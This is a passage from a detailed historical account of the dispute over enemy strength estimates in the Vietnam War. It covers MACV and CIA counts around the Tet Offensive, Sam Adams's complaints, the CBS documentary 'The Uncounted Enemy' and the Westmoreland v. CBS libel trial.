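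Adding MACV's 120,000 militia to the four categories the estimate counted would have given a total of 418,000 to 453,000. The estimators had a fair reason not to add unlike groups together, but they could have printed the militia figure separately, with a warning.

Adams also disputed the estimate's statement that little information was available on the strength of the Assault Youth. He had followed the evidence since February, and he listed documents from the organisation's own command, extensive records from one Viet Cong region, and a number of provincial and district rosters. The problem, he wrote, was "an absence of research".

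The gaps affected other parts of the estimate. The table of Communist supply needs covered only regulars and service troops, 153,000 to 158,000 people. Adams thought it omitted more than 100,000 others who ate as much: 50,000 cadre, 30,000 village guerrillas and 30,000-odd Assault Youth and labourers. Counting them would have raised the food requirement by about 70 percent. He also doubted the estimate that the Viet Cong were recruiting 3,000 to 5,000 men a month, because a CIA study in progress suggested more. If the recruitment figure was too low, losses would appear likely to overtake replacements sooner than they really would.

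His own total was "something over half a million". He did not show the addition, but his figures of 118,000 regulars, 70,000 to 80,000 service troops, 120,000 guerrillas, 100,000 cadre and 120,000 militia add up to 528,000 to 538,000. The guerrilla figure is his upper limit. With 80,000 guerrillas, the middle of the estimate's range, the total is just under half a million, not counting any Assault Youth. His claim that the official text hid a large number of people was better supported than his total.

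Adams called the draft incoherent, less than candid, timid and unwise. He said its history was "one of attacks by soldiers and politicians, and retreats by intelligence officials". The published version made only one substantive change to the strength paragraphs he criticised. The draft had no number for the political cadre, partly because MACV's range of 75,000 to 85,000 left out many full-time officials at district level and above. The estimators added that range and called it the "hard core", which at least indicated that there were others. Adams had asked for a figure of at least 100,000.

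### The figures for the press

The public could not have read the warning in paragraph 37, because the CIA did not declassify a sanitised copy of the estimate until December 1975. In 1967 reporters depended on what officials chose to tell them, and MACV had been preparing a briefing on enemy strength since the autumn.

CIA officers saw a draft of it in October and objected. Walsh, who wrote the agency's defence against Adams in 1975, called it one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin's village. Carver, who had made the September agreement, reminded the Pentagon that same month that the irregulars still mattered, so the unease extended beyond dissenters like Adams.

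That November, MACV told the press that enemy strength was 242,000, which was within the estimate's range for the Military Force. In August, by Abrams's account, reporters had been hearing a figure of about 299,000. Enemy strength therefore appeared to have fallen by 57,000 while the intelligence agencies were admitting to one another that they had undercounted most of the enemy.

The November estimate was 44,000 to 69,000 lower than the total of 292,000 in MACV's official order of battle for May, and the whole fall came from changes to two categories. Dropping the political cadre removed 39,000, and replacing the old count of irregulars with a count of guerrillas removed another 23,000 to 43,000. Over the same period, the count of regulars rose by 3,000 and that of service troops by 10,000 to 15,000. Had MACV kept its old definition of irregulars and used its September study, the count of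 irregulars would have risen by 72,000.

A briefer could truthfully have said that the new total was a narrower count than the old one. To show a real decline, he would have had to recalculate the earlier figures on the new basis, and the estimators had said the data were too poor for that.

The White House was collecting its own statistics. The CIA file list *Vietnam Statistics Sep-Dec 67* (1967) records a meeting there on 17 November about Vietnam data. That same month, Rostow circulated "The Little Blue Book", a set of war statistics prepared by MACV's headquarters.

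Westmoreland returned to Washington in mid-November, as the administration was trying to show that the war was not a stalemate. On 21 November he told the National Press Club that "the end begins to come into view". He said the enemy had been winning in 1965 and was now losing. He described a coming phase when the South Vietnamese would take over more of the fighting and American forces could begin to leave.

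Parts of the estimate supported him. The CIA had concluded that Communist strength was declining, that recruitment was getting harder and that the Communists would need a major effort to keep their regulars and guerrillas near their present numbers. But the estimators had been much more cautious about what would follow. They wrote in the October draft that falling morale and quality had not yet impaired the Communists' overall military effectiveness, and that the Communists could keep up a protracted war for at least another year. The CIA's *Review of the Situation in Vietnam*, which looked back over 1967, found that the war had developed unevenly, with successes on both sides.

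## 1968 to 1973: the Tet Offensive, the recount and Adams's complaints

On 30 and 31 January 1968, when both sides had promised a truce for Tet, the Vietnamese new year, Communist forces attacked towns and bases throughout South Vietnam. Ford reports that in two days they struck 39 of the 44 provincial capitals, 71 of the 242 district capitals, nearly every allied airfield and Saigon itself, where they got into the grounds of the American embassy. Their losses were very heavy, and the popular uprising their leaders had hoped for did not happen. But the shock ended most of the previous autumn's optimism in Washington, and on 31 March President Johnson announced that he would seek negotiations and would not run again.

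### The last count before the attack

MACV updated its order of battle on 31 January, the day most of the Tet attacks began. Moïse, in *The myths of the Tet Offensive*, gives the updated total for Communist military forces as 225,346: 115,016 regulars, 37,725 service troops and 72,605 guerrillas. The total had fallen by 10,506 since October, and guerrillas accounted for 8,695 of the fall.

In August 1967 Davidson, MACV's intelligence chief, told the officers compiling the figures that combat strength, and particularly the number of guerrillas, "must take a steady and significant downward trend", and wrote that he was convinced this reflected the enemy's true state. Moïse (2018), in *Failures to Communicate*, thinks that Davidson almost certainly believed this and that it may have been true that August. But the officers he had instructed were also his main source of information, so he would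 be slow to hear of any increase.

In the last months of 1967, the Communists recruited more heavily in the South and sent far more men from the North. Norman House, who led the team evaluating enemy strength in the five northernmost provinces, said that Graham disparaged reports of unusually large forces on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. When House found solid evidence of a newly arrived North Vietnamese unit, he could "seldom if ever" get permission to list it.

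House said this in the 1980s, as a witness for CBS in the libel case, but MACV's own officers also came to a similar conclusion. After Davidson and Graham had left Vietnam, these officers reviewed the evidence and concluded that the October figure was far too low and that enemy strength had risen by more than 20,000 between October and January. MACV's October total was 235,852. Adding 20,000 gives about 256,000, so the January count was at least 30,000 too low, even without correcting the October total.

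### Carver reopens the argument

On 13 February Carver, who had made the September agreement, wrote that recent events were a reason to reconsider counting only the main and local forces. He strongly suspected that members of the secret self-defense forces, and perhaps the Assault Youth, had caused much of the "urban excitement". He complained that MACV had written these and other groups "out of the record". Two days later his office told Helms that MACV had designed its bookkeeping "more to maximize the appearance of progress" than to show the enemy's total resources.

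That month, according to the CIA's 1975 statement, the agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Joint Staff also used the CIA's higher figures in a joint paper on enemy manpower, which General Wheeler sent to the Secretary of Defense.

On 19 March the *New York Times* reported that the CIA now believed the enemy had been significantly stronger before the offensive than American officials thought at the time. Moïse identifies the source as Daniel Ellsberg, who had given documents to the reporter Neil Sheehan and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. The article also disclosed Westmoreland's exclusion of the political cadre and hamlet irregulars, and said these two groups had played a major role in the assault on the cities. Komer had predicted such a leak the previous September, when he told Carver that a higher figure would get out within hours.

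The next day Carver sent Helms a summary of the dispute, CIA's *The "Order of Battle" Problem* (1968). The CIA now put the enemy's total strength on the eve of Tet at 515,000 to 600,000. MACV's figures for the end of November, including 84,000 political cadre, totaled 307,477.

The biggest surprise in the paper is the CIA's new figure of 160,000 regulars on the eve of Tet. In November the estimators had been "reasonably confident" of 118,000, a number even Adams had not contested, and MACV had counted just under 115,000. The CIA attributed the difference from MACV's count to 22,000 men in units that had infiltrated since November and 24,000 in specialised elements missing from MACV's list. The estimators could hardly have counted the new arrivals, but the specialised troops were presumably already in the country. Adding them to the 118,000 gives about 142,000 regulars in November 1967, a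 fifth more than the agencies had estimated.

Carver stressed that most of the increase in the CIA's estimate came from correcting old omissions. He wrote that most parts of the enemy organisation had shrunk somewhat since 1966, apart from the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong main forces.

He also objected that MACV had deducted every reported enemy death from the military forces alone, so its total fell by about 21,000 even after it belatedly added some 20,000 North Vietnamese. The CIA wanted to spread the losses over the whole enemy organisation. MACV later gave good grounds for doing so when Davidson broke down the 45,000 deaths it claimed up to the end of February, which included 5,000 political cadre and 5,000 civilians.

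On 25 March, General William DePuy told the "Wise Men", a panel of senior figures advising Johnson, that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a jurist and diplomat on the panel, asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?" He had compared MACV's claims of enemy killed and wounded with its figure for enemy strength and found that hardly anyone could be left in the field.

### The April conference and the estimate of 1969

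After the leak, officers from MACV and the Pacific command came to Washington in April to try to reconcile the figures. The CIA's representatives proposed a total of 480,000 to 615,000. This included an "insurgency base" of 210,000 to 230,000, essentially the irregulars, whom MACV again refused to count. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had defended MACV's figures in 1967, now thought some kind of number was possible.

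Wheeler explained MACV's refusal to Clifford, the Secretary of Defense, on 22 April. MACV had interrogated what it called a representative cross section of prisoners from the offensive, and none had admitted belonging to any of the disputed groups. MACV also argued that if thousands of armed sympathisers existed, they would probably have joined the attack, but that the population had rejected the Viet Cong.

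Both points are evidence against Carver's suspicion that the irregulars had been prominent in the cities, but much weaker evidence that the irregulars did not exist. Part-time militiamen who stayed near home were unlikely to be captured in a battle in a provincial capital, and members of secret cells had good reason to deny belonging to them.

Wheeler then told Clifford that there was "a much larger issue" than method. He said that accepting the higher total would be "contrary to our national interest", because the public would not distinguish soldiers from an insurgency base and the enemy would gain a psychological advantage in negotiations. Abrams and Komer had made much the same argument the previous summer.

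MACV's one concession was to accept that its order of battle did not always reflect every source of intelligence and agree to adjust for this. Wheeler said the adjustments had no appreciable effect on the gap. According to the editors' note to his memorandum, MACV accepted no substantive changes.

This time Helms reported the disagreement. He sent Rostow a memorandum on the strength estimates on 2 May and met Wheeler and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency the next day. According to Walsh's record of the meeting, in CIA's *April 1968 OB Conference* (1968), Helms explained that the agencies could not agree on the size of the accepted categories or on whether the irregulars belonged in the estimates. The participants agreed that the figures had "a high degree of political sensitivity", and that any presentation should clearly separate the combat threat from the political and irregular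 one. Admitting a split was less risky for Helms than it had been in November, because the CIA's figures had already appeared in the newspaper and he had no joint text to issue.

By the following summer the agencies had agreed on a text that included an estimate of the militia's size. *SNIE 14.3-69 Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam* (1969), dated 17 July, put the self-defense forces at 80,000 to 120,000. The estimators warned that the evidence was limited and that they gave the figure "only to suggest a rough order of magnitude".

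The intelligence chiefs also used a footnote to dispute the estimate of how many North Vietnamese had arrived in the South in 1968. The main text gave a figure of about 250,000, and possibly as many as 300,000. The heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and of Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence wrote that 250,000 was the best single figure and might be too high. The head of Army intelligence was McChristian, who had brought Westmoreland the unwelcome count in 1967.

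The table compares three counts. The sums in the last row are calculated from the printed figures and exclude the Assault Youth from the 1969 column. The CIA's combined figure for service troops and guerrillas, and the military subtotal that depends on it, are calculated from the CIA's total.

| Category | MACV, January 1968 | CIA, eve of Tet | Joint estimate, March 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 115,016 | 160,000 | 170,000–195,000 |
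| Service troops and guerrillas | 110,330 | 175,000–220,000 | 115,000–180,000 |
| *Military subtotal* | 225,346 | 335,000–380,000 | 285,000–375,000 |
| Political cadre | 84,700 | 80,000–120,000 | 80,000–100,000 |
| Self-defense forces | no number | 100,000 | 80,000–120,000 |
| **Sum** | 310,046 | 515,000–600,000 | 445,000–595,000 |

The 1969 estimators thought that total military strength in March was "about the same" as in the months before Tet. If so, the November 1967 range of 223,000 to 248,000 was 62,000 to 127,000 too low. Part of this gap exists because the newer count included two divisions, or roughly 20,000 men, and other forces of unstated size just outside South Vietnam. But the two divisions account for at most about a third of the gap.

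### Did Tet prove the higher count right?

Carver later defended the figures he had agreed to in Saigon. He argued that the enemy's inability to follow up the offensive showed it had lacked the strength, and that the figures were therefore "essentially in the right ball park". Wirtz goes further, suggesting that MACV had overestimated the combat forces.

The opening assault of the Tet Offensive does not refute either side's estimate of enemy strength. The historian Gerald DeGroot puts the attackers at 84,000, and MACV had counted 115,016 enemy regulars. Even if MACV's count was right, the enemy could have mounted the attack by committing most of its regulars at once.

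It would have had more trouble keeping up the fighting, and Moïse has strong evidence against both men on this point. In 1967, an average of about 780 Americans died in action each month. The figure rose to 2,124 in February 1968 and 2,169 in May, the worst month of the war. It exceeded 1,000 in twelve of the eighteen months from January 1968, but had done so only once before. South Vietnamese losses stayed above their earlier level for even longer.

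Westmoreland and others compared Tet to the Battle of the Bulge, Germany's last great offensive in the west, which began in December 1944. Five months later the German army had ceased to exist, but the Communists killed more Americans per month in the first half of 1969 than they had in 1967.

Casualties are only a rough guide to the size of an army, however, because reinforcements can replace a small army's losses. MACV counted 251,455 Communist troops in October 1968, some 26,000 more than it had counted in January. Moïse doubts that the forces really grew, given the year's losses, and infers that the January figure was too low. But *SNIE 14.3-69* estimated that the Communists lost nearly 300,000 people in 1968 and gained 310,000 to 400,000 through infiltration and recruitment, so their forces could have grown. Better evidence for Moïse's conclusion comes from MACV's own analysts, who by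 October admitted having missed about 24,000 troops in January. The later review implied a larger error.

Carver's defence is also hard to reconcile with his own paper of March 1968. The low end of the range he sent Helms in that paper was 515,000, above the Saigon agreement's high end of 334,000.

Tet therefore discredited the agreed total, but it did much less to settle the argument of 1967. The clearest error was in the number of regulars, whom both sides had thought they could count. The largest disputed item had been the village militia, and fighting in the cities could reveal little about how many people were digging bunkers in the hamlets. Ford believes, and the *Times* reported, that irregulars took part in substantial numbers, but MACV's prisoner interrogations suggest otherwise. After the offensive, the best evidence for a large militia was still the captured documents and MACV's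 own studies.

### Strength, intentions and surprise

The CIA's headquarters did no better than MACV at anticipating the offensive, although most of its Vietnam analysts believed the enemy was much larger, which suggests that the low count was not the main cause of the surprise. Between 21 November and 19 December 1967, the CIA's Saigon station sent three assessments warning of a nationwide offensive. The second, dated 8 December, concluded from captured documents and prisoner interrogations that the coming campaign would probably decide the war's future direction.

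Headquarters analysts had already disputed the first warning on 2 December. On 8 December they issued their own study, arguing that the Communists were hanging on and felt no need to change their methods. A week later Carver forwarded the station's second paper to Rostow, adding that it was not the agency's considered view and that some of its assumptions seemed "questionable from our perspective here in Washington". In February his office told Helms that the intelligence community had thought the Communists were committed to a strategy of protracted war, as they had been "until they changed it". The error was about the Communists' intentions, so adding 120,000 militiamen to a table of enemy strength would not have corrected it.

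MACV's low estimates of enemy strength made the correct reading of enemy intentions harder to believe. Joe Hovey, a CIA officer in Saigon who noticed signs of the Tet Offensive in captured documents, wrote a formal warning with his superior in December 1967. Moïse argues that they could not make it convincing because they relied on MACV's figures. The Communist plan was wildly optimistic even for the forces the Communists really had, and it would have made no sense for an enemy as weak as MACV described. The omission of regular troops from the figures mattered most. Moïse thinks the surge in infiltration should have been the clearest sign that something large was coming, but MACV's staff kept it out of the official reports.

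Two commanders show the difference an accurate count could make. General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the region around Saigon, knew that the enemy was stronger than MACV said. He took the warnings seriously and moved troops closer to the capital in January. Near Hue, Brigadier General Foster LaHue did not doubt the estimates. When large Communist forces occupied the city, he did not believe it at first and sent units far too small to drive them out. The comparison is imperfect because Weyand also had good intelligence from enemy radio traffic. Even he apparently gave no clear warning to the general commanding American units inside Saigon, about thirty miles away.

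General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel that reviewed intelligence work, asked Helms for a report on the warnings before Tet. Helms gave the job to R. Jack Smith, whose directorate had rejected the station's first warning. Smith's interagency group reported in June that existing estimates of enemy losses, infiltration and recruitment "had degraded our image of the enemy". The group attached the station's paper of 8 December but, Ford found, left out Carver's covering note, both headquarters rebuttals and the station's third warning. Ford concludes that the report was incomplete and not fully candid.

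### Adams goes through channels

On 27 May 1968 Adams sent a nine-page complaint to the CIA's Inspector General, the official who investigates misconduct and mismanagement inside the agency. He made four charges:

- The CIA had misused its researchers. Its intelligence directorate assigned nobody full-time to the southern enemy until late 1966, about a year and a half after American troops arrived in force.
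- It had misdirected their work, by neglecting captured documents and the Viet Cong's political organisation. He had found only one detailed CIA memorandum on the subject.
- It had lacked the courage to press well-documented findings about Viet Cong manpower. He called the September agreement largely "a series of capitulations".
- It had been slow to correct its failures. His own office had urged research on the neglected parts of the order of battle in January 1967, and the work began that December.

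Adams acknowledged that the CIA had twice put higher figures in writing in 1967, but said it had not directly challenged MACV in either paper. The CIA later cited such papers as proof that it had suppressed nothing. Adams also noticed that the CIA had been willing to confront MACV since the offensive began, but he thought this "show of pluck" had come too late.

The Inspector General's staff reported on 1 August and did not accept the charges. Because the complaint questioned Helms's own conduct, Helms then appointed a review board of senior CIA officials under his deputy, Vice Admiral Rufus Taylor. Taylor was not a neutral choice, since in November 1967 he had suggested to Helms that officials emphasise the "great" progress in Vietnam, partly to counter "the peaceniks". The board upheld the Inspector General on 1 November and recommended sending the case to the President's advisory board,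 as Adams had requested.

Taylor and the Inspector General both spoke to the advisory board's chairman, and Taylor briefed its members on 25 November. Adams met the board's executive secretary on 3 December, after which CIA management considered the matter closed. The agency's account records no finding by the board. It calls the Inspector General's investigation extremely thorough, but gives only the verdict and mentions no new examination of the captured documents. All three bodies considered the CIA's conduct, and none investigated MACV.

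Helms invited Adams to recommend reforms, which Adams did in January 1969. Sinclair (2006), in *A Review of Who the Hell Are We Fighting?*, quotes Adams's memoir on a meeting where Helms asked whether Adams would have had him "take on the whole military" and said that reporting a million more Viet Cong would have made no difference to policy. Helms may have been right about policy. Sinclair, who had once worked at the desk next to Adams's, thinks the American approach to the war changed only gradually even after Tet. But even if an accurate estimate would have had little effect, that was no argument against writing one.

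Adams stayed at the CIA and complained again on 4 December 1972, making two accusations of fabrication, one of them about MACV's order of battle. The Inspector General passed his written complaint to the Army, which replied in January that it had no authority to investigate a joint headquarters and that the proper authorities had already looked into the controversy. If the Army meant the 1968 inquiries, those had examined a different organisation, not MACV.

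Adams also accused the CIA's Associate Deputy Director for Intelligence of fabricating figures on enemy strength and supplies. Walsh held that post in 1975, when he wrote the agency's defence against Adams. Adams never put this charge in writing. Inspectors were already reviewing the office responsible for the figures, and they interviewed its staff. The staff described thin evidence and difficult analysis but did not report fabrication, and the inspectors took the matter no further. Adams resigned from the agency, effective 1 June 1973.

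## 1975 to 1985: the public charge and Westmoreland v. CBS

Adams was preparing for a public fight well before he left the CIA. In 1969 he took documents from the agency and buried them in the woods near his farm in Virginia, according to an article reposted by Sam Adams Associates for Integrity in Intelligence, a group that gives an award in his name. After resigning in 1973, he travelled the country looking for former officers who could confirm that MACV had covered up the true figures. *Harper's* printed his account, "Vietnam Cover-up: Playing War with Numbers", in May 1975. His editor there was George Crile, who later produced the CBS documentary.

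Adams's main target changed. His 1968 complaint was about the CIA, and in *Harper's* he accused both the agency and the military. The documentary blamed Westmoreland and his staff and covered the CIA's part only briefly. By 1984 a jury was hearing evidence on whether one general had been dishonest, a much narrower question than how a national estimate had come to hide a disagreement.

### The Pike committee

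In 1975 the House Select Committee on Intelligence, under Representative Otis Pike, investigated how well the intelligence agencies had performed. Adams testified on 18 September that the military had falsified its estimates of enemy strength. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, replied in his *Letter to the Honorable Otis G. Pike from W. E. Colby* that an objective review of the CIA's record could not substantiate the charges. He also answered Adams in person on 3 December, in his *Statement by W.E. Colby* (1975).

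The Pike Committee's report covered Tet under the heading "Failure to adapt to a new kind of war" and gave the order of battle its own section. But most of its first forty pages were about secrecy and the committee's trouble getting information, with headings such as "Delay", "Silenced witnesses" and "Deletions". The committee and the CIA were hostile to each other. A CIA history says that agency officials "came to detest the committee" and that many observers thought Pike was using the hearings to further his Senate ambitions.

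### What the documentary added

CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy: A Vietnam Deception* on 23 January 1982. The full-page newspaper advertisement for it was a drawing of officers around a table under the word "CONSPIRACY", according to Rollins in *Historical Interpretation or Ambush Journalism*. Mike Wallace, the chief correspondent, told viewers they would see evidence of "a conscious effort, indeed a conspiracy" in military intelligence to suppress and alter reports on the enemy.

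Much of the programme retold Adams's story, but it added a charge about infiltration. According to CBS, MACV's analysts had reported more than 25,000 North Vietnamese coming south in each of the five months before Tet, while the official reports never showed more than 8,000 a month. Colonel Russell Cooley, whom CBS introduced as the head of the infiltration analysts, said higher headquarters sent the figures back each time with different ones to use. He blamed Graham, MACV's chief of estimates, who replied, "I never blocked any reports."

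Westmoreland unexpectedly supported part of this. He told Wallace that infiltration had been about 20,000 a month since the autumn. Wallace then reminded him that he had put the monthly figure at 5,500 to 6,000 on *Meet the Press* in November 1967. Westmoreland answered, "If I said that, I was wrong."

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. At 25,000 men a month, the total over five months is 125,000. Subtracting 6,000 a month, the top of the range Westmoreland gave on television, leaves 95,000 unreported. If the monthly total was instead 20,000, his later figure, the gap falls to 70,000. Crile put it at over 100,000 on the programme. In March 1968, the CIA had attributed only 22,000 of the regulars missing from MACV's count to newly infiltrated units. Many other arrivals may have replaced men lost from existing units, but CBS did not try to reconcile the numbers in the programme.

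The broadcast also made the strength estimate look worse than it was. Wallace said that Americans heard of an enemy of only 248,000 instead of more than half a million, but only the larger total included the political cadre. Adding the cadre raises the estimate's upper figure to 333,000, which is still far below half a million.

### The attack on CBS's methods

Three days after the broadcast, Westmoreland held a press conference with Bunker, Carver, Davidson and others. According to *Vietnam War*, a reference article, they complained that CBS had rehearsed one interview, shown one witness the interviews with others, given Westmoreland too little notice of the subject, and spliced answers improperly. In May, *TV Guide* published "Anatomy of a Smear", by Don Kowet and Sally Bedell. Lichty writes in *Westmoreland v. CBS* that the article charged the programme with at least eight major errors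 and breaches of CBS procedure.

Van Gordon Sauter, the president of CBS News, then asked Burton Benjamin, a senior producer, to investigate. Benjamin read the transcripts of about 20 hours of interviews and spoke to 32 people. According to Lichty's summary, Benjamin found the programme "seriously flawed". He concluded that it was unbalanced, that it had not proven a conspiracy, and that its makers had coddled friendly witnesses and treated hostile ones harshly.

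Sauter received the report on 8 July 1982 and issued his own memorandum a week later. He criticised parts of the broadcast but said that CBS News stood by it and supported its substance. CBS also conceded that a conclusion of conspiracy was "inappropriate", as NBC Nightly News reported in *Libel Suit/Westmoreland* (1984). The concession was significant because the advertisement had consisted largely of the word "conspiracy".

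Benjamin had investigated how CBS made the programme. Moïse thinks, roughly, that the producer treated witnesses unfairly but was right about the events. CBS used Benjamin's report to defend the broadcast, but when Westmoreland's lawyers asked for it, CBS called it a confidential self-evaluation, and several press organisations supported that claim. Leval (1983), in *Westmoreland v. CBS, Inc*, ordered CBS to hand it over, because a company could not publicly cite a study as vindication and then refuse to disclose it. At the trial, however, the same judge upheld CBS's objection to the report as evidence, in *Westmoreland v. CBS Inc* (1984).

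### What Westmoreland had to prove

Westmoreland sued CBS, Wallace, Crile, Adams and Sauter in South Carolina, his home state, on 13 September 1982. He asked for $120 million, which he said he would give to charity. The Capital Legal Foundation, a conservative group, represented him without charge, and its head, Dan Burt, was his chief lawyer. David Boies, who led the defence, had the case moved to New York, where it came before Judge Pierre Leval.

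American law makes it very hard for a public official to win a libel case. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required the official to show that the defendant published a defamatory falsehood knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was. The official must prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter test than the usual civil one, under which the more probable account wins. The rule leaves some falsely accused officials without a remedy so that reporters don't stop writing about official conduct for fear that an honest mistake will ruin them. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, told NBC just before the trial that under such a threat he might avoid controversial documentaries.

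Lawyers call the required state of mind "actual malice", a misleading term because it does not mean spite. Leval (1984), in *Westmoreland v. CBS INC*, pointed out that a reporter who loathes his subject is not liable for a charge he has researched responsibly and sincerely believes. The distinction mattered for Adams, who had pursued his accusations since 1967 and whose complaint to the Army had accused Westmoreland of court-martial offences. Leval decided to say "state of mind" instead of "actual malice" in front of the jury.

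CBS asked Judge Leval to end the case before trial. It argued that the highest officials should have no right to sue over criticism of how they performed their public duties, and Leval postponed deciding that question. CBS also argued that "conspiracy" was merely an opinion. Leval answered that the case centered on the accusation that Westmoreland had made his officers give false reports, which the law did not protect as opinion.

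CBS's best argument was that it had investigated for about a year and interviewed more than 80 people. Leval thought that if Westmoreland could show only bias and incomplete research, CBS might well be entitled to win without a trial. A reporter's earlier suspicions, he wrote, could even be evidence of sincerity. But a reporter with good evidence for a charge may still be liable if he knowingly makes that evidence look stronger than it is, and Leval found four pieces of editing that a jury ought to consider:

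- Hawkins had told CBS that certain figures were "crap". CBS cut the words identifying them as old figures inherited from the South Vietnamese, so he seemed to be describing the ones he defended at Langley in August 1967.
- Wallace said that the head of MACV's delegation had received the 300,000 ceiling from Westmoreland personally. The programme then went straight to Colonel George Hamscher, whom viewers could have taken for that man. Hamscher belonged to the Pacific command's staff and had never said that Westmoreland gave him an order.
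- Crile asked McChristian a hypothetical question about what a ceiling on estimates would amount to, and he answered "falsification of the facts". Wallace introduced this as a comment on "General Westmoreland's instructions", although McChristian had firmly denied that Westmoreland gave any.
- Wallace read from Abrams's cable about an "image of success" and told Westmoreland it was his own.

The last of these was the least misleading, since Westmoreland had sent a cable agreeing with Abrams. The McChristian edit was worse because it made McChristian appear to confirm that there had been an order, when he had denied it.

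Leval also planned to have the jury give separate verdicts on truth and on state of mind. A single verdict for CBS would not have shown whether the jurors believed the broadcast or only thought that CBS had believed it. With separate verdicts, Westmoreland could win no damages and still get a finding that the programme was false. The Israeli general Ariel Sharon had just had a similar result in his suit against *Time*. In January 1985 the jury found the magazine's report false but did not find actual malice, though it added that the magazine had acted "negligently and carelessly".

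The plan also put Westmoreland at risk, because a jury could now reject his case on the question of truth itself. He carried the burden of proof, so jurors who thought the broadcast was probably false, but were not convinced of it, would have had to decide against him. The public would surely have misread that verdict as a finding that the programme was true.

### What the CIA handed over

Both sides used subpoenas and the Freedom of Information Act to get the government's files. By April 1984 the CIA had given them declassified portions of 600 documents, about 6,000 pages. It refused to release two others, and a Washington judge upheld the refusal in Jackson (1984), *Westmoreland v. CBS, Inc.*

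One of the two documents was the Inspector General's 1968 report on Adams's complaint. The CIA argued that its inspectors could not compel anyone to talk and therefore had to promise confidentiality. The other document was a draft history of Helms's years as Director by R. Jack Smith, who had been Deputy Director for Intelligence in 1967. CBS wanted to use the draft to test an affidavit that Helms had given for Westmoreland, and said it had heard that the CIA had destroyed or misplaced many notes and minutes of meetings.

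John Roberts (1984), then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, noted in a memorandum of 2 November 1984, *Westmoreland/CBS Trial*, that CBS wanted to question Carver about Helms's staff meetings. The government had so far kept the surviving minutes of those meetings from disclosure. Smith's history, which the CIA released much later, shows why such records mattered. It is the source for the November 1967 meeting at which Helms told Kent to make every effort to avoid dissent.

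Helms agreed to give a deposition but refused to let CBS videotape it, partly because he suspected the network of collecting material for future broadcasts. Jackson sided with him in the resulting dispute, which has confused citations ever since. The federal appeals court in Washington took up the matter in a 1985 decision by Judge MacKinnon, 770 F.2d 1168, and that August it ordered CBS to pay Helms's legal fees (Los Angeles Times, *CBS Ordered to Pay Helms' Legal Fees*).

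Writers often cite this side appeal as if it were the libel case. The University of Virginia School of Law's *General William Westmoreland Sues CBS for Documentary, The Uncounted Enemy* makes a related mistake by citing 584 F. Supp. 1206, Jackson's 1984 order from the district court in Washington, as a 1985 appeals court decision. The libel trial took place in the Southern District of New York, as 82 Civ. 7913, and Leval's main published opinion is 596 F. Supp. 1170.

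### Westmoreland's witnesses

The trial opened on 9 October 1984. Burt argued that MACV and the CIA had honestly disagreed about whom to count and how many there were. His witnesses were generally more senior than those who later appeared for CBS. They included Rostow, Davidson, Graham, Carver and McNamara.

Crile had not interviewed several of the people best placed to know what Westmoreland told his superiors. The news report *Producer Tells CBS Jurors of Rationale on Interviews* names Bunker, Admiral Sharp, Davidson and Komer among them, and says Crile generally saw no reason to interview the officials on Burt's list. Westmoreland had recommended most of those officials to CBS in June 1981. Leaving out Davidson is hard to defend, because he took over MACV's intelligence staff around the start of June 1967 and ran it during most of the alleged deception. He was not a detached witness, however,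 because he had told his staff in August 1967 that the enemy's combat strength must show a downward trend.

Graham testified for three days. He swore that he had not attended the August 1967 conference at Langley and had been in Saigon at the time. Hamscher, however, remembered him as the military's principal negotiator there and as the leader of a separate Pentagon meeting to cut the figures. General George Godding, who had headed MACV's delegation, testified that he had not seen Graham at the conference. CBS had said that Westmoreland gave the ceiling to the delegation's head in person, but Godding, like Graham, testified for Westmoreland.

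Carver testified for four days in November. He was a valuable witness because it was harder to call the figures a military fraud if the CIA's chief negotiator had accepted them. But both sides' exhibits included his cables of September 1967, among them his complaint to Helms about MACV's stonewalling.

Westmoreland gave much the same two reasons for leaving out the self-defense forces as he had given CBS: that they had little military value and that the press might misinterpret a larger total. He also said that in May 1967 he had briefed his immediate superiors, whom he took to be Bunker and Sharp, not the President, on the higher figures. If he did, he had not hidden the count from them, whatever he later told his staff about a ceiling. He said Hawkins was at the briefing, but Hawkins said he did not recall it.

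### The officers who testified for CBS

Boies opened the defence on 8 January 1985 and soon afterwards played filmed interviews and read depositions from former intelligence officers. Farber (1985) reported their testimony in the *New York Times* article *In Testimony for CBS, Ex-Officers Say Enemy Count Was Distorted*. Lieutenant Marshall Lynn said a colonel had ordered him in the summer of 1967 to cut enemy supply units by 25 percent. Lieutenant Richard McArthur said his superiors had halved his guerrilla figures that autumn, and that a colonel told him, "Lie a little, Mac," when he protested. That colonel had since died.

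Hamscher called the idea of a ceiling dishonest, but said the cuts at the Pentagon were not, because they followed a formula for gains and losses. He also said he did not know whether Westmoreland himself had ordered a ceiling, or why. Graham denied being present for the cuts, so Hamscher's account proves little about who was responsible.

Leval told the jurors, "Dishonesty is what the case is about," and reminded them that they were not deciding whether MACV's reports were accurate or whether it had been right to exclude the militia. Much of the defence's most vivid evidence concerned those two questions. Adams testified that the militia had caused a third of American casualties, and Allen, who had been Carver's deputy, said studies put its share as high as 40 percent. Daniel Friedman, a twice-wounded veteran, used a grenade to show the jurors how easy it was to make a booby trap. This was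 good evidence against Westmoreland's view that the militia hardly mattered, but he could have held that view honestly.

Allen also attacked the estimate itself. *CBS and the Defendants Battle Back*, a summary based on the trial transcript, quotes him calling it "essentially a dishonest piece of paper" and its publication "the mistake of the century". He said the CIA had "sold out" its integrity by agreeing to the estimate. His testimony came closer than any other to the question of false consensus, and it criticized his own agency, which was not on trial.

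McChristian and Hawkins did Westmoreland the most damage. McChristian said that in early May 1967 he brought Westmoreland a draft cable to Washington with much higher enemy figures, and that Westmoreland said, "If I send that cable to Washington, it will create a political bombshell." In his CBS interview three years earlier, McChristian had described the bombshell only as his impression of what Westmoreland felt. Memories do not usually become more exact with time, so the wording of the quotation is somewhat uncertain. But Westmoreland himself had told CBS that he rejected the figures partly for political reasons.

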